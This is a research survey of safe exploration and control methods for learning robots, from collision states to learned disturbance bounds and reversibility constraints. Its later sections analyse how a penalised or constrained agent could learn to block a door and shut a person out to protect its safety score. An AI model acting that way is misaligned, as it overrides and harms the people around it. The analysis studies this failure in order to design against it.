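In robotics, *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually collides with an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. If failure means collision, the largest safe set from game theory consists of all the other states.

LaValle notes in *The region of inevitable collision* that this region is hardly larger than the obstacle at low speeds but grows dramatically with speed. The example robot needs 10 cm to brake to a stop from 1 m/s and about 77 m from 100 km/h.

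The definition covers every trajectory, so it doesn't specify a conservative policy. A robot doesn't have time to test them all. If it tests only one, such as full braking, the method becomes the same as certifying a single policy.

Fraichard and Asama's definition covers both fixed and moving obstacles, but applying it requires predicting where the moving ones will go. They use it to plan motions for a robot that has limited sensors and may meet unexpected obstacles. The plan must never bring the robot to a state where it could not avoid an obstacle that suddenly came into view.

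For a robot that can see 8 m ahead and meets only stationary obstacles, this rule limits the speed to 8.9 m/s, from which the robot needs 8 m to stop under full braking. If an obstacle might approach at 2 m/s, the limit falls to about 7.2 m/s, because the obstacle covers some of the distance while the robot brakes. The lower limit ensures only that the robot stops before the obstacle arrives, and the obstacle may still run into it.

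*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* guarantees "passive motion safety", meaning that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. It uses this weaker guarantee because it treats absolute safety as impossible to guarantee in general for a robot with a limited view among unknown moving objects. The conservative policy is braking, and the safe region is the set of states in which the robot is stopped, whether or not something is about to hit it. A robot can meet this standard in a crowd, but the standard does not protect a cyclist who cannot stop in time.

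### Flight plans that end in a circle

*Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees* (Schouwenaars, How and Feron, 2004) uses circling instead of stopping as the conservative policy, because an aeroplane must stay above a minimum speed. The aircraft detects obstacles only within a certain radius. Every second it plans a new short path towards its goal, so it flies only the first part of each plan. Each plan must end in a left or right circle that lies inside the detected area and touches no obstacle. The circle is the safe region, and the conservative policy is to finish the current plan and keep circling.

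Once the aircraft has one such plan, it will have a valid plan at every later step, because it can always fly the rest of the old plan and add one more second of circling. The planner may find a better plan, but if it finds nothing or runs out of time, the aircraft can keep flying the old one.

A standard optimiser solves the planning problem, which includes the run-time check. For each rectangular obstacle, every point of the path must lie to its left, to its right, above it or below it on the map. The same conditions apply to eight points on the final circle. A narrow obstacle could fit between two neighbouring points, so Schouwenaars and colleagues derive how many points the planner needs for a given obstacle width. They also enlarge the obstacles slightly so that the circle cannot clip a corner.

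The simulated aircraft flew at 2 to 4 m/s, could turn at up to 30° per second and could sense 30 m ahead. At full speed, its tightest turn had a radius of about 7.6 m. Its goal was 70 m east and 57 m north, and it planned six seconds ahead.

| Obstacles | Must each plan end in a circle? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | No | Reached the goal in 28 s |
| Corridor blocked at the far end | No | Crashed after 17 s |
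| Corridor blocked at the far end | Yes | Took another route and reached the goal in 33 s |
| Wider dead end | Yes | Flew in and circled safely without reaching the goal |

Without the safety condition, the aircraft entered a dead end too narrow to turn round in and crashed. With the condition, it stayed out because it had no room to circle inside. The wider dead end did have room, so the aircraft could enter safely but needed another planning method to get out. The condition guarantees safety but not progress, so the aircraft can circle for ever and never complete its mission.

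Almost every plan took less than a second to compute on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. But the proof assumes that nothing within view moves and that no wind disturbs the aircraft. A second aircraft could cross a circle that was clear when the first one planned it. Schouwenaars and colleagues were still working on disturbances and on several aircraft planning together.

### A backup policy for a learning agent

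In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. On a real power plant, some of those trials could cause damage. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, call a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward is below a set threshold. They then divide the states into three groups:

- From a supercritical state, no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens.
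- From a critical state, some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.
- From a safe state, no action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.

The backup policy must return the agent from critical states to the safe region, a known area of safe states. Before trying an action, the agent consults a "safety function", which estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the agent took the action and then followed the backup policy. The action is acceptable if this reward is at or above the threshold. This is the same calculation as for a safety value under one named policy, with the reward minus the threshold as the margin.

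Hans and colleagues tested this on a simplified gas turbine. At each step the agent can raise or lower the fuel level f by 0.05, or leave it alone. More fuel gives more power but can cause a humming h that damages the turbine. After each change in fuel, the new humming is the larger of 2fh and f/5. Humming therefore tends to build up when f is above 0.5 and die away when it is below. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)², and any reward below −1 is fatal.

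A state can earn a high reward even when the agent can no longer avoid a fatal step. At f = 0.9 and h = 3, the reward is about 2.9, more than twice the best policy's average. Even if the agent cuts the fuel at every step from there, the humming rises to 5.1, then 8.2, then 12.2. The reward falls to about 1.9, then 0, then −3.6, so the third step is fatal.

In the first experiment, the backup policy raised the fuel at levels up to 0.4 and lowered it otherwise. In the second, the agent learned a backup policy from 324 transitions recorded while a teacher ran the turbine. Both agents explored outwards from the starting state in stages, and neither caused a fatal transition. The learned backup policy was less safe than it could have been, so the agent rejected harmless actions and explored a smaller area. Even so, the data from each experiment were enough for one learning method to match the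 best possible average reward of 1.166. By contrast, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an extra backup policy to enlarge the set that hand-designed ones can certify.

The turbine results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation with only two state variables. The safety function is fitted to past observations, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety if the fit is wrong. Hans and colleagues left open how large that error is.

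Only the agent's fuel choices cause movement in the simulation. Under the definitions, another agent's behaviour would count as chance, and an action is fatal if it has any nonzero probability of leading to a fatal transition. An otherwise harmless action would therefore be forbidden if another agent might respond to it in a way that caused damage, however unlikely that response.

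## 2011–2019: Learning agents that must keep a way back to safety

The gas turbine of Hans and colleagues was simulated, so a fatal step only meant restarting the simulation. A real robot that crashes while learning may need repairs before it can learn more, and it may hurt someone. From about 2011, researchers looked for ways to train agents on real machines without that risk. One approach was to compute a safe set and keep the robot inside it. Another was to let the agent go only where it could still get back to its starting state or to a state it already knew to be safe.

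### Why real hardware forced the issue

In *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, Gillula (2013) explains that engineers rarely let agents learn on physical robots, because misleading training data could lead to a dangerous action. Those who did usually made failure harmless first. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) mention a helicopter with a trained pilot ready to take over, a car that practised power slides on an empty test track, and an acrobatic quadrotor (a four-rotor helicopter) inside a safety net. They object that handing control to a pilot often ends in an accident, and that a net works for only one demonstration. Training in simulation first saves time on the real machine, but small differences between simulated and real conditions can disrupt a neural network.

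Learning on hardware also takes a lot of human labour. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Leave no Trace* that most learning algorithms begin every attempt from the same starting conditions, so someone has to reset the robot and its surroundings each time. If the robot knocks an object it needs out of reach, learning stops until a person arrives. Designers can write rules against such actions, but the rules soon need exceptions. For example, a rule that stops a robot from hitting itself has to allow clapping.

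### A safety controller around the learner

In work published from 2011, Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin wrapped the learning controller inside a safety controller, which they computed by solving a game against the worst possible disturbance. In one physical experiment, a quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved. The designers knew only limits on the vehicle's motion. Failure meant losing sight of the vehicle, and the disturbance was the vehicle's motion. Even with the vehicle still in view, a state was unsafe if the vehicle was close enough to the edge of the picture to drive out of view before the quadrotor could follow.

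As with the robot on the icy floor, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the disturbance bound. A bound that is too wide may stop a quadrotor from flying low even when it is safe to do so, and one that is too narrow may let it crash.

In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) let the disturbance bound vary from state to state and learned it from flight data. Their program periodically recomputed the safe set while the learning algorithm ran. A real quadrotor learned an altitude controller this way that outperformed their hand-tuned one.

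A learned bound can be wrong, however. In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues objected that this method had no principled way to handle outliers, measurement noise or states the robot had not yet visited. They proposed modelling the disturbance statistically and checking during flight whether the model was still right. Fisac and colleagues developed both ideas further in 2017.

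### Estimating the disturbance at each state

Fisac and colleagues wanted a supervisor that would work with any learning algorithm and interfere only when safety required it. They tested it on the vertical motion of a quadrotor, with altitude x₁, vertical speed x₂ and a thrust command u between 0 and 1:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x)

The constants k and k₀ came from a ground test with a weighing scale. The disturbance d(x) stands for every vertical acceleration that the rest of the model leaves out. Failure means hitting the floor or the ceiling, which is 2.8 m up. The program uses the model and a bound on d to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation for V, then stores the result in a table. The basic switching rule is the same as Mitchell and Tomlin's. The learner acts freely while V(x) > 0, and otherwise the safety controller applies the maximising action. Any action that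 kept V from falling would be enough, but the maximising one leaves more room for error if the model is wrong.

To find the bound, they treat d as an unknown but fixed function of the state and estimate it with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, here one in which nearby states tend to have similar values. Each measurement of d is the acceleration that the craft actually showed minus the acceleration that the model predicted. From these measurements the program calculates a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for every state, including states that the craft has never visited. The bound is

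m(x) − z·s(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ m(x) + z·s(x),

where z sets the level of confidence. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96.

The 95% applies to each state separately. If 25 states were independent, the chance of the bound being right at all of them would be only 28%. Neighbouring states are not independent, so the true figure is higher, but still below 95%. A safe set that depended on the bound being right everywhere would therefore have a rather weak guarantee.

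### Why any level of V can be a fallback boundary

Fisac and colleagues prove that the bound does not have to be right everywhere. Choose any number α of zero or more, and take the set of states where V is at least α. The proof that the controller can hold the system in this set goes as follows:

1. Once V has stopped changing as the time limit grows, the controller has an action at every safe state that keeps V from falling, whatever the disturbance does within its bound.
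2. The system moves continuously, so it can leave the set only by passing through a state where V equals α.
3. If the bound is right at all those states, the safe action keeps V from falling there. The system stays in the set, even if the bound is wrong everywhere else.

The robot driving at a wall shows why this helps. Suppose oil covers the last 2 m before the line and cuts the robot's braking from 5 m/s² to 2 m/s², but the model does not include the oil. If the robot starts braking where V is 0, at 10 m and 10 m/s, it reaches the oil at about 4.5 m/s and crosses the line at about 3.5 m/s. If it starts braking where V is 3, at 13 m and the same speed, it stops 3 m short of the line, before reaching the oil. Every state where V equals 3 is at least 3 m from the line and so outside the oil, where the model is accurate.

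The craft is therefore safe if the bound is correct everywhere on at least one level between zero and its present V. It is hard to know when to stop trusting the lower levels and retreat.

### Checking the model during flight

Computing a new safe set takes seconds or minutes, which may be too long for a craft that has just encountered unexpected wind, so Fisac and colleagues propose two faster checks on the existing set.

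The global check estimates the probability that at least one level between zero and the current V has a correct bound at every state on it. When this probability drops to a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the craft is well inside the safe set. This gives a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for all time. But each level contains infinitely many states, so the program has to sample them, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 samples at once. Checking each level separately allows about 25 samples per level and gives a more cautious estimate. Even separate checks can be too slow for a robot's onboard computer.

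The local check covers only the current state x. It calculates λ(x), the probability that d(x) lies within the bound, given all measurements so far. Immediately after the program computes a bound, λ is 0.95 everywhere. If later measurements move the estimated mean by one standard deviation without changing the spread, λ falls to about 0.83. The switching rule lets the learner act only if V(x) > 0 and λ(x) is above a threshold.

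The local check takes little computation, but it guarantees only that, with probability at least λ, the safe action keeps V from falling at the current moment. It gives no assurance about the states that follow. Fisac and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic and used this version in flight.

The 2014 method was stricter. When a measured disturbance came close to the edge of its bound, the program made the current level of V the new boundary and did not lower it until it had a new model. Akametalu and colleagues tested this on a quadrotor with an initial bound ten times narrower than the one they had used before. The craft hit the ground twice without the check, but with it the craft retreated to the state with the highest computed V. It stayed there until it had a new model, from which it computed a usable safe set. It stopped following its path in the meantime, which seems reasonable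 when the model is wrong everywhere.

### Three flights

In the first flight by Fisac and colleagues, the quadrotor had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 m and 0.1 m. It began in mid-air with every weight in its learned controller set to zero, so it went into free fall. At the boundary of the safe set, the safety controller commanded full thrust, and the craft slowed and hovered just above the floor. At about 40 seconds, the learner made it climb. By about 60 seconds it was roughly following the path, and the safety controller took over only during fast descents. The craft never crashed. This flight used only the basic switching rule, with a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s².

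The overrides also slowed learning, because the algorithm improves by observing the effects of its own commands and learned little while the safety controller was replacing them. Akametalu and colleagues had already tried a remedy in simulation, where a cart had to swing a pole upright without leaving a track one metre long. They added a penalty that rose steeply as V approached the boundary, and the algorithm learned the task sooner and needed fewer overrides. The algorithm can learn from the penalty to stay away from the boundary, and the constraint still holds if it fails to learn this.

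In the second flight, the craft followed the same path with hand-tuned starting weights and recomputed its safe set as it gathered data. After 10 seconds, it fitted a Gaussian process and computed a new set, which took about 2 seconds. This set was too permissive because the disturbance bound was based on too few measurements to be accurate. The craft soon measured disturbances near the edge of the bound, and the local check repeatedly stopped it from descending. A third set, computed from 20 seconds of data, lay between the cautious original and the permissive second one. After that, low confidence caused no more overrides. The craft eventually flew outside its original safe set, but it stayed inside the final one throughout the flight, even before it had computed that set.

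The third flight used a lighter quadrotor, which wind disturbs more easily. It followed a slow wave-shaped path with a bound of ±2 m/s², which was ample for normal conditions. At about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan. The fan stood on the floor and pointed sideways and slightly upwards, so its effect grew as the craft descended. The craft had to divert some power from controlling its height to staying level and in place. Without the local check, it struck the ground repeatedly, then did so again the next time the path took it low. With the check, it detected the mismatch near the floor, withdrew, and stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

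The fan test is good evidence that a robust safe set needs monitoring, since the craft without the check had a robust safe set and still crashed. It is weaker evidence that the local check would be enough elsewhere. External cameras measured the craft's position, a separate controller handled its sideways motion, and the wind strengthened gradually on the way down, which gave more warning than a disturbance that began at full strength would have. The theory also treats the disturbance d as a fixed function of the state, but the fan changed that function in mid-flight. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another variable, so that old measurements count for less.

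### Faster updates

The craft in the fan test never found out whether it could fly safely in the wind, because the experimenters had turned off the recomputation of safe sets for that flight. Recomputation was practical only for systems with about two state variables. Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, sped it up for a quadrotor model with ten variables:

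1. They split the model into two systems with four variables and one with two, which reduced the number of grid points from nearly 10¹⁷ to about 12 million. An update still took just over three hours.
2. They started each update from the previous V instead of from the present margin. This cut the time to 22 minutes.
3. They solved the problem on a coarse grid first and refined the answer on a fine one. This cut it to about two minutes.

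With the simulator and the other programs also running, an update took 206.6 seconds on average. For the two-variable model, routine updates took 0.13 seconds instead of 2.60.

Herbert and colleagues also repeated the wind test in simulation. The drone withdrew to a smaller set, learned the new disturbance and updated its safe set. The wind was pushing the drone up, away from the floor, so after the update it could safely fly low again. The update took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43, but this hardly shortened the wait, because gathering data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the time.

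With the larger model, an update takes more than three minutes. The quadrotor has to stay in a reduced safe set for that time, and in a busy place the conditions could change again before the update finishes. The split is also exact only for some systems. It works here because a quadrotor that stays nearly level moves almost independently in each direction.

### Keeping the starting state within reach

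The return requirement of Moldovan and Abbeel needs no list of failures. Their agent does not know exactly how its environment works, but it assigns probabilities to the different possibilities. An exploration policy π is safe if some return policy ρ satisfies

E[ Pr( ρ reaches s₀ from S_T ) ] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is the starting state, T is the time of the recall, and S_T is the agent's state at that time. E averages over the possible environments and the states to which π might have taken the agent. The user chooses δ.

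The order of the terms matters because a single return policy has to work in every possible environment. Suppose the way home is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in. A route home exists in both, but the agent does not know which one to take, so it is not safe under the formula.

Planning with an average environment would also be a mistake. If a door is equally likely to be always open or always locked, an agent that planned with the average would treat each attempt as having a 50% chance of success and expect to get through after a few tries. But it would actually have a 50% chance of being stuck permanently.

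Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They therefore use a stricter safety condition that a computer can check quickly. Every policy that passes is safe, but the condition may also reject some safe policies. In their grid experiments, the stricter condition overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

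Moldovan and Abbeel's main test simulated a rover on a real map of Mars, covering 2 km by 1 km in squares of 20 m. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter many craters that it could not leave. They measured its progress over 15,000 steps of exploration by how much it reduced the entropy, or total uncertainty, of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Average planning time per step |
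|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average terrain did as badly, even with a required return probability of 0.98. No plan could guarantee a return, because the terrain heights were never completely certain. Among the rovers with a requirement, the less cautious ones learned more, so choosing the required probability still means trading knowledge against the risk of losing the rover.

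### Growing a region of safe return

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm solves a large optimisation problem at every step. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) reduces the computation by assuming that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. The agent doesn't know which states are safe. Each state s has a safety score r(s), which must stay above a threshold h. The agent can measure the score only at the states it visits, and the measurements are noisy, but it knows that the score changes by at most L per unit of distance.

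From a set S of states already known to be safe, the agent may add a state s if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Safe:** r(s′) − ε − L·dist(s, s′) > h for some state s′ in S, where ε is the accuracy of the measurements.
- **Reachable:** a single action leads from some state in S to s.
- **Returnable:** a path leads from s back to S, and every state on it passes the safety test.

For example, suppose the score at one square, after subtracting ε, is at least 5 above the threshold, and the score changes by at most 2 per metre. Every square less than 2.5 m away is then safe. A square 2 m away at the bottom of a pit passes this test but fails the last condition if the rover cannot climb out.

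In practice, the program replaces the score r with a cautious estimate from a Gaussian process. It sends the agent to the most uncertain state that might enlarge the safe set, measures the score there and repeats. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach, to within ε, without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck. They demonstrate the method with a rover on digital terrain maps.

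The agent can start without a backup policy as long as it starts somewhere safe, and a single state where it can stay put is enough. But the method makes a strong assumption, that the terrain never changes, because the program never removes a state from the set it has classified as safe. A rockfall across the only way back would break the guarantee.

### Learning how to undo the task

Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead, and with it the guarantee. Their agent learns two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy puts everything back for the next attempt. Before the forward policy takes an action a in state s, the program checks whether

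Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min.

Q_reset is the reset policy's expected total reward after that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, Q_reset is the probability that the reset will succeed. When Q_reset is too low, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy then fails N times in a row, the program treats the state as irreversible and requests a "hard reset", which in practice a person carries out.

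The reset policy is also learning, so its estimates are unreliable at first, especially for unfamiliar states. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train several estimates from different random starting points. Designers can then block an action if any estimate is too low or, if they accept more risk, only if all of them are.

All the experiments were in simulation. In a small grid with states that the agent could not leave, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In another task, a robot arm had to push a puck without knocking it out of reach. The agent learned a little more slowly than one that got a hard reset after every attempt, but it reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. A two-legged running robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many hard resets and ended with a substantially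 higher reward, because it spent less time lying at the bottom of the cliff.

The reset policy also helped in a task where nothing could go wrong, catching a ball in a cup. Without resets, the agent kept the ball in the cup once it had caught it and never learned to catch it from below. The reset policy took the ball out again so the agent could practise.

The agents in these studies had fewer accidents, but they still had some because they had to learn which states were irreversible. That is acceptable when a mistake wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but much less so for a quadrotor above a crowd. Researchers are still working on learning without human resets, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a recent benchmark for it.

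### What each approach needs, and what it protects

| Method | What the designer must supply | What the agent learns | What the method protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Approximate equations of motion, a failure set and an initial disturbance bound | The disturbance at each state | The robot, from the listed failures |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | A starting state and probabilities for the possible environments | Which environment it is in | The way back to the starting state |
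| Turchetta and colleagues | The result of every action, a safe place to start, a threshold and the limit L | Which states are safe | The robot, from unsafe states and from getting stuck |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | A reward for a successful reset | How to return, and from where | Whatever the reset reward covers |

This method requires the most knowledge of physics, but it can control a machine that cannot pause to plan. Fisac and colleagues admire Moldovan and Abbeel's analysis but point out that grid worlds leave out the dynamics that make many real robots dangerous. A quadrotor in free fall, for example, cannot wait six seconds for its next plan the way a rover can.

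Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as a property of policies, not states, so they object to Gillula and Tomlin's use of safe regions. This objection does not apply to all-or-nothing guarantees like the braking robot's. It also largely does not apply to the statistical bounds of Fisac and colleagues, because they treat the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, so it is the same each time the system visits a given state.

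The approaches differ most in how they treat damage that nobody listed as a failure. The rule that Fisac and colleagues tested in flight would allow a quadrotor to break a vase as long as it avoided the floor and ceiling, because the vase was not in the failure set. A rule that requires return to the starting state would forbid breaking the vase even if nobody had thought to prohibit it, provided that the state includes the vase. That rule would not have protected a vase in the Mars rover experiments, because the rover's state was only the square it stood on. In the locomotion experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, the reset reward was high when the robot was standing upright, so a robot could have smashed something and still passed by standing up again. To protect an environment as the agent found it, the designer has to include the environment in the state or the reward.

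A safety requirement is much harder to meet if the agent must be able to undo what it has done, because this rules out irreversible tasks such as making an omelette. Eysenbach and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that the agent can undo at least one of the best possible outcomes.

A fuller description of the environment also includes more things that other people can change. If a visitor takes the puck, the reset policy will fail no matter how carefully the agent has acted, and its estimates will then classify the agent's recent actions as irreversible. Similarly, the quadrotor stopped flying the lower part of its path because of a fan that the experimenters had switched on. That retreat was reasonable, since the wind could have made the quadrotor crash. The agent without its puck is in no danger, yet it becomes more reluctant to act, which is close to what critics objected to in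 2018.

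## 2018–2019: The objection that the agent is penalised for what others do

In June 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind objected that the agent would be penalized if another agent or an event in the environment made the safe region unreachable. They raised this in their paper with the vase and omelette examples, which discussed two families of methods together. The methods of Moldovan and Abbeel and of Eysenbach and colleagues keep the agent's starting state within reach, while those of Mitchell and colleagues, Gillula and Tomlin, and Fisac and colleagues keep a safe region within reach.

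The 2019 revision, renamed *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, still cites both families but now traces the problem to comparing the present state with the starting state. When a person moves something, the change affects a robot that must be able to return to where it began differently from one that must be able to stop safely, so the objection could be right about the first robot and wrong about the second.

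### The argument, step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. Whether the safe region is within reach depends only on the current state.
2. Other agents and natural events help to determine that state.
3. The criterion keeps no record of what caused the state.
4. When something else puts the safe region out of reach, the agent therefore bears the cost.
5. If the cost is a penalty, the agent gains by preventing the event whenever prevention costs less than the penalty it can expect to pay.

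Suppose the braking robot is driving at 10 m/s with 12 m clear in front of it. It needs 10 m to stop, so V is 2. A person then comes through a side door and pushes a cart into the robot's path, 8 m ahead. V drops to −2, and even under full braking the robot will hit the cart at about 4.5 m/s.

The robot would be in the same state if nobody had come in, the obstacle had been 12 m away all along, and the robot had driven on for 0.4 seconds without braking. The distance, the speed and V are identical whether a person or the robot caused the loss. Adding a record of causes to the state would not change V, because the robot's stopping distance does not depend on who moved the cart.

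The designer can prepare for the cart by assuming that one may appear 8 m ahead at any moment. The robot must then always be able to stop within 8 m, so it must never exceed √80 ≈ 8.9 m/s. At that speed a 100 m corridor takes 11.2 seconds instead of 10 on every trip, even when no one comes in.

Now suppose the designer uses a penalty instead. The robot loses 10 points if it can no longer stop in time and 1 point if it blocks the side door. A person brings in a cart on 30% of trips. If the robot drives at 10 m/s and leaves the door alone, it loses 10 × 0.3 = 3 points on average, so it does better by blocking the door and shutting the person out.

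In this example, the robot gains from blocking the door whenever it loses less reward by doing so than the penalty multiplied by the probability that the cart comes. Raising the penalty makes this worse. With a penalty of 100, the robot would block the door even if the cart came on only one trip in fifty.

Step 5 can still fail when the first four hold. The robot may be unable to prevent the event. Or it may receive the same penalty whatever it does, in which case the penalty doesn't affect its choices.

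### What a constraint changes

The three control methods that Krakovna and colleagues cite forbid or override actions instead of subtracting points for losing the safe region, so the agent loses some freedom to act. Gillula and Tomlin's quadrotor, for example, had to avoid every position from which the ground vehicle could have escaped its view, even if the driver did not want to escape.

Akametalu and colleagues are a partial exception, because they added a penalty near the boundary of the safe set to speed up learning. A learner trained that way could in principle reduce its penalty by keeping other things away from the boundary.

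Replacing the penalty with a constraint does not automatically save the person at the door. Suppose that driving at 8.9 m/s makes the robot late and costs it 2 points. Its options are then as follows:

| What the robot does | Cost under the penalty | Cost under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Drives at 10 m/s and leaves the door alone | 3 on average | Forbidden |
| Drives at 8.9 m/s and leaves the door alone | 2 | 2 |
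| Blocks the door and drives at 10 m/s | 1 | 1 |

Both robots block the door. Under the constraint, 10 m/s is safe only when no cart can come in, so blocking the door makes the faster speed available.

The machines in the control papers had no such option. A quadrotor cannot stop the wind, and in the tracking experiment it could not steer the ground vehicle, so it could only move somewhere less exposed. This limitation protects bystanders as long as the machine can do little except move. A robot that has arms and can plan to use them on doors would need some further rule.

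### When a penalty and a constraint agree

If the robot could not block the door and lost 4 points instead of 2 for being late, the constrained robot would slow down. The penalised robot would not, accepting an average loss of 3 points to avoid losing 4. Raising the penalty above 13.3 would make the penalised robot slow down too.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, ask when a large enough penalty always has this effect. Their agent maximises

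G − p·ρ,

where G is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and p is the penalty for failure. In a system that moves in steps, ρ is γᵗ if the agent fails at step t and zero if it never fails. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so a distant failure also counts for less.

They assume that every action has a certain outcome. They also assume a limit T on how long the agent can postpone failure once failure has become unavoidable. Under these assumptions, they prove that some finite penalty is large enough. Above it, every policy that is best for the penalised agent is safe, and is also the best of the safe policies. The main idea is simple:

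1. An agent that stays in the largest safe set never fails, so its score does not depend on p.
2. An agent that leaves the set fails within T steps, so its expected loss from that moment is at least p·γᵀ.
3. Rewards are bounded, so a large enough p outweighs anything the agent could gain by leaving.

Penalties larger than necessary do no harm in theory, but in practice they can make learning unstable. It is hard to know how large a penalty is enough, because the required size grows exponentially with the time between the mistake and the failure.

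Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses a point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains a point per second while it falls, and then breaks. Suppose crossing the shelf takes five seconds and the weight of future rewards shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every second. By their formula, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, 39 if it lasts three and 295 if it lasts five.

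A badly chosen reward also raises the penalty threshold for keeping the agent out of unsafe states. In a simplified satellite model, the agent received 1 point per step for being near the right height, regardless of its speed. In some of the rewarded states, the satellite could no longer avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. Making those states less attractive than the safe ones required a penalty of 111.

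The equivalence no longer holds if the designer accepts some risk. In one of their examples, a single action earns a reward and leads to failure, and the best policy within the permitted risk takes this action 10% of the time. The penalised agent always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At 10 it has no preference, so no penalty reliably produces the best policy. Ramirez and colleagues found the same kind of failure in their example with cos x.

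Other people make outcomes uncertain, so the proof does not cover the cart. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to disturbances as long as a robust safe set exists. For the cart at 8 m one exists, because the robot can stay below 8.9 m/s. But if someone might push a cart into the robot even while it is standing still, no state is robustly safe. For such cases they suggest limiting the probability of failure, and they expect that penalising failure would make the agent's policy worse. They have not proved this, but it supports a narrower version of the 2018 objection, that penalties are least reliable where other people can cause a failure the agent cannot prevent.

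Some popular learning algorithms weaken the equivalence further, because they reward the agent for acting partly at random. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty then reproduces the constraint exactly, because the agent has some chance of taking every action, including the unsafe ones. A large enough penalty can make the chance of an unsafe action as small as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold the agent's most likely action is safe. The designer can then deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action.

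As a useful side effect, the reward for randomness draws the agent away from states with few safe actions. In a simulation with a penalty for leaning too far, a pendulum trained this way stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. A simulated hopping robot also became harder to destabilise, but some versions achieved this by standing still.

### Which events cost the agent anything

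What an outside event costs the agent depends on whether the model includes it and whether the agent can prevent it.

| | The agent can prevent the event | The agent cannot prevent the event |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes it | The agent gives up some freedom or stops the event, whichever is cheaper | The agent gives up some freedom in advance and stays safe |
| The model leaves it out | A planning agent does not foresee it, but a learning agent may discover that preventing it pays | The agent may suddenly find itself outside the safe set |

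Wind within its bounds belongs in the top right cell because a robust safe set already allows for it. The 2018 description of an outside event suddenly making the safe region unreachable does not fit this case.

The objection does apply to the bottom right cell, which includes the cart if the designer assumed an empty corridor, and the fan that the experimenters switched on under Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor. In these cases the machine has to make an emergency manoeuvre or retreat because of something it did not do, whether safety is imposed as a constraint or as a penalty.

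The bottom left cell is the most worrying for a penalised learner. A planner whose model contains no carts has no reason to block the door, but an agent that learns by trial and error needs no model of carts. If it happens to block the door on some trips and scores better on those, it will learn to block it again.

The robot can sometimes prevent harm even when it cannot prevent the event that would cause it. If it cannot block the door, it can still slow to 8.9 m/s as it passes. Penalising it for a cart that someone else pushed is useful here because it teaches the robot to slow down near the door. The robot would have no reason to do so if the designer excused every loss that another person caused.

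The usual definition of an unsafe state ignores these distinctions. For example, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a state as unsafe if failure within a time limit is very likely no matter what the agent does.

### What a control engineer could reply

The criterion ignores causes, which a control engineer can reasonably defend because a robot must avoid collisions whoever causes them. If a cart is 8 m ahead, the robot should brake or swerve, and the right choice does not depend on who put the cart there. Blame may matter afterwards, and traffic rules divide it between drivers, but a supervisor with a tenth of a second to act needs only to compute what the robot can still do.

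The engineer could also point out that people do many irreversible things without affecting a collision-based safe region. In *AI Safety* (2018), a blog post from the same month as the original paper, Krakovna gives the example of a person eating. An agent that must keep its starting state reachable has a reason to prevent the meal, because eating can't be undone. The braking robot has no such reason, because the meal doesn't affect its ability to stop.

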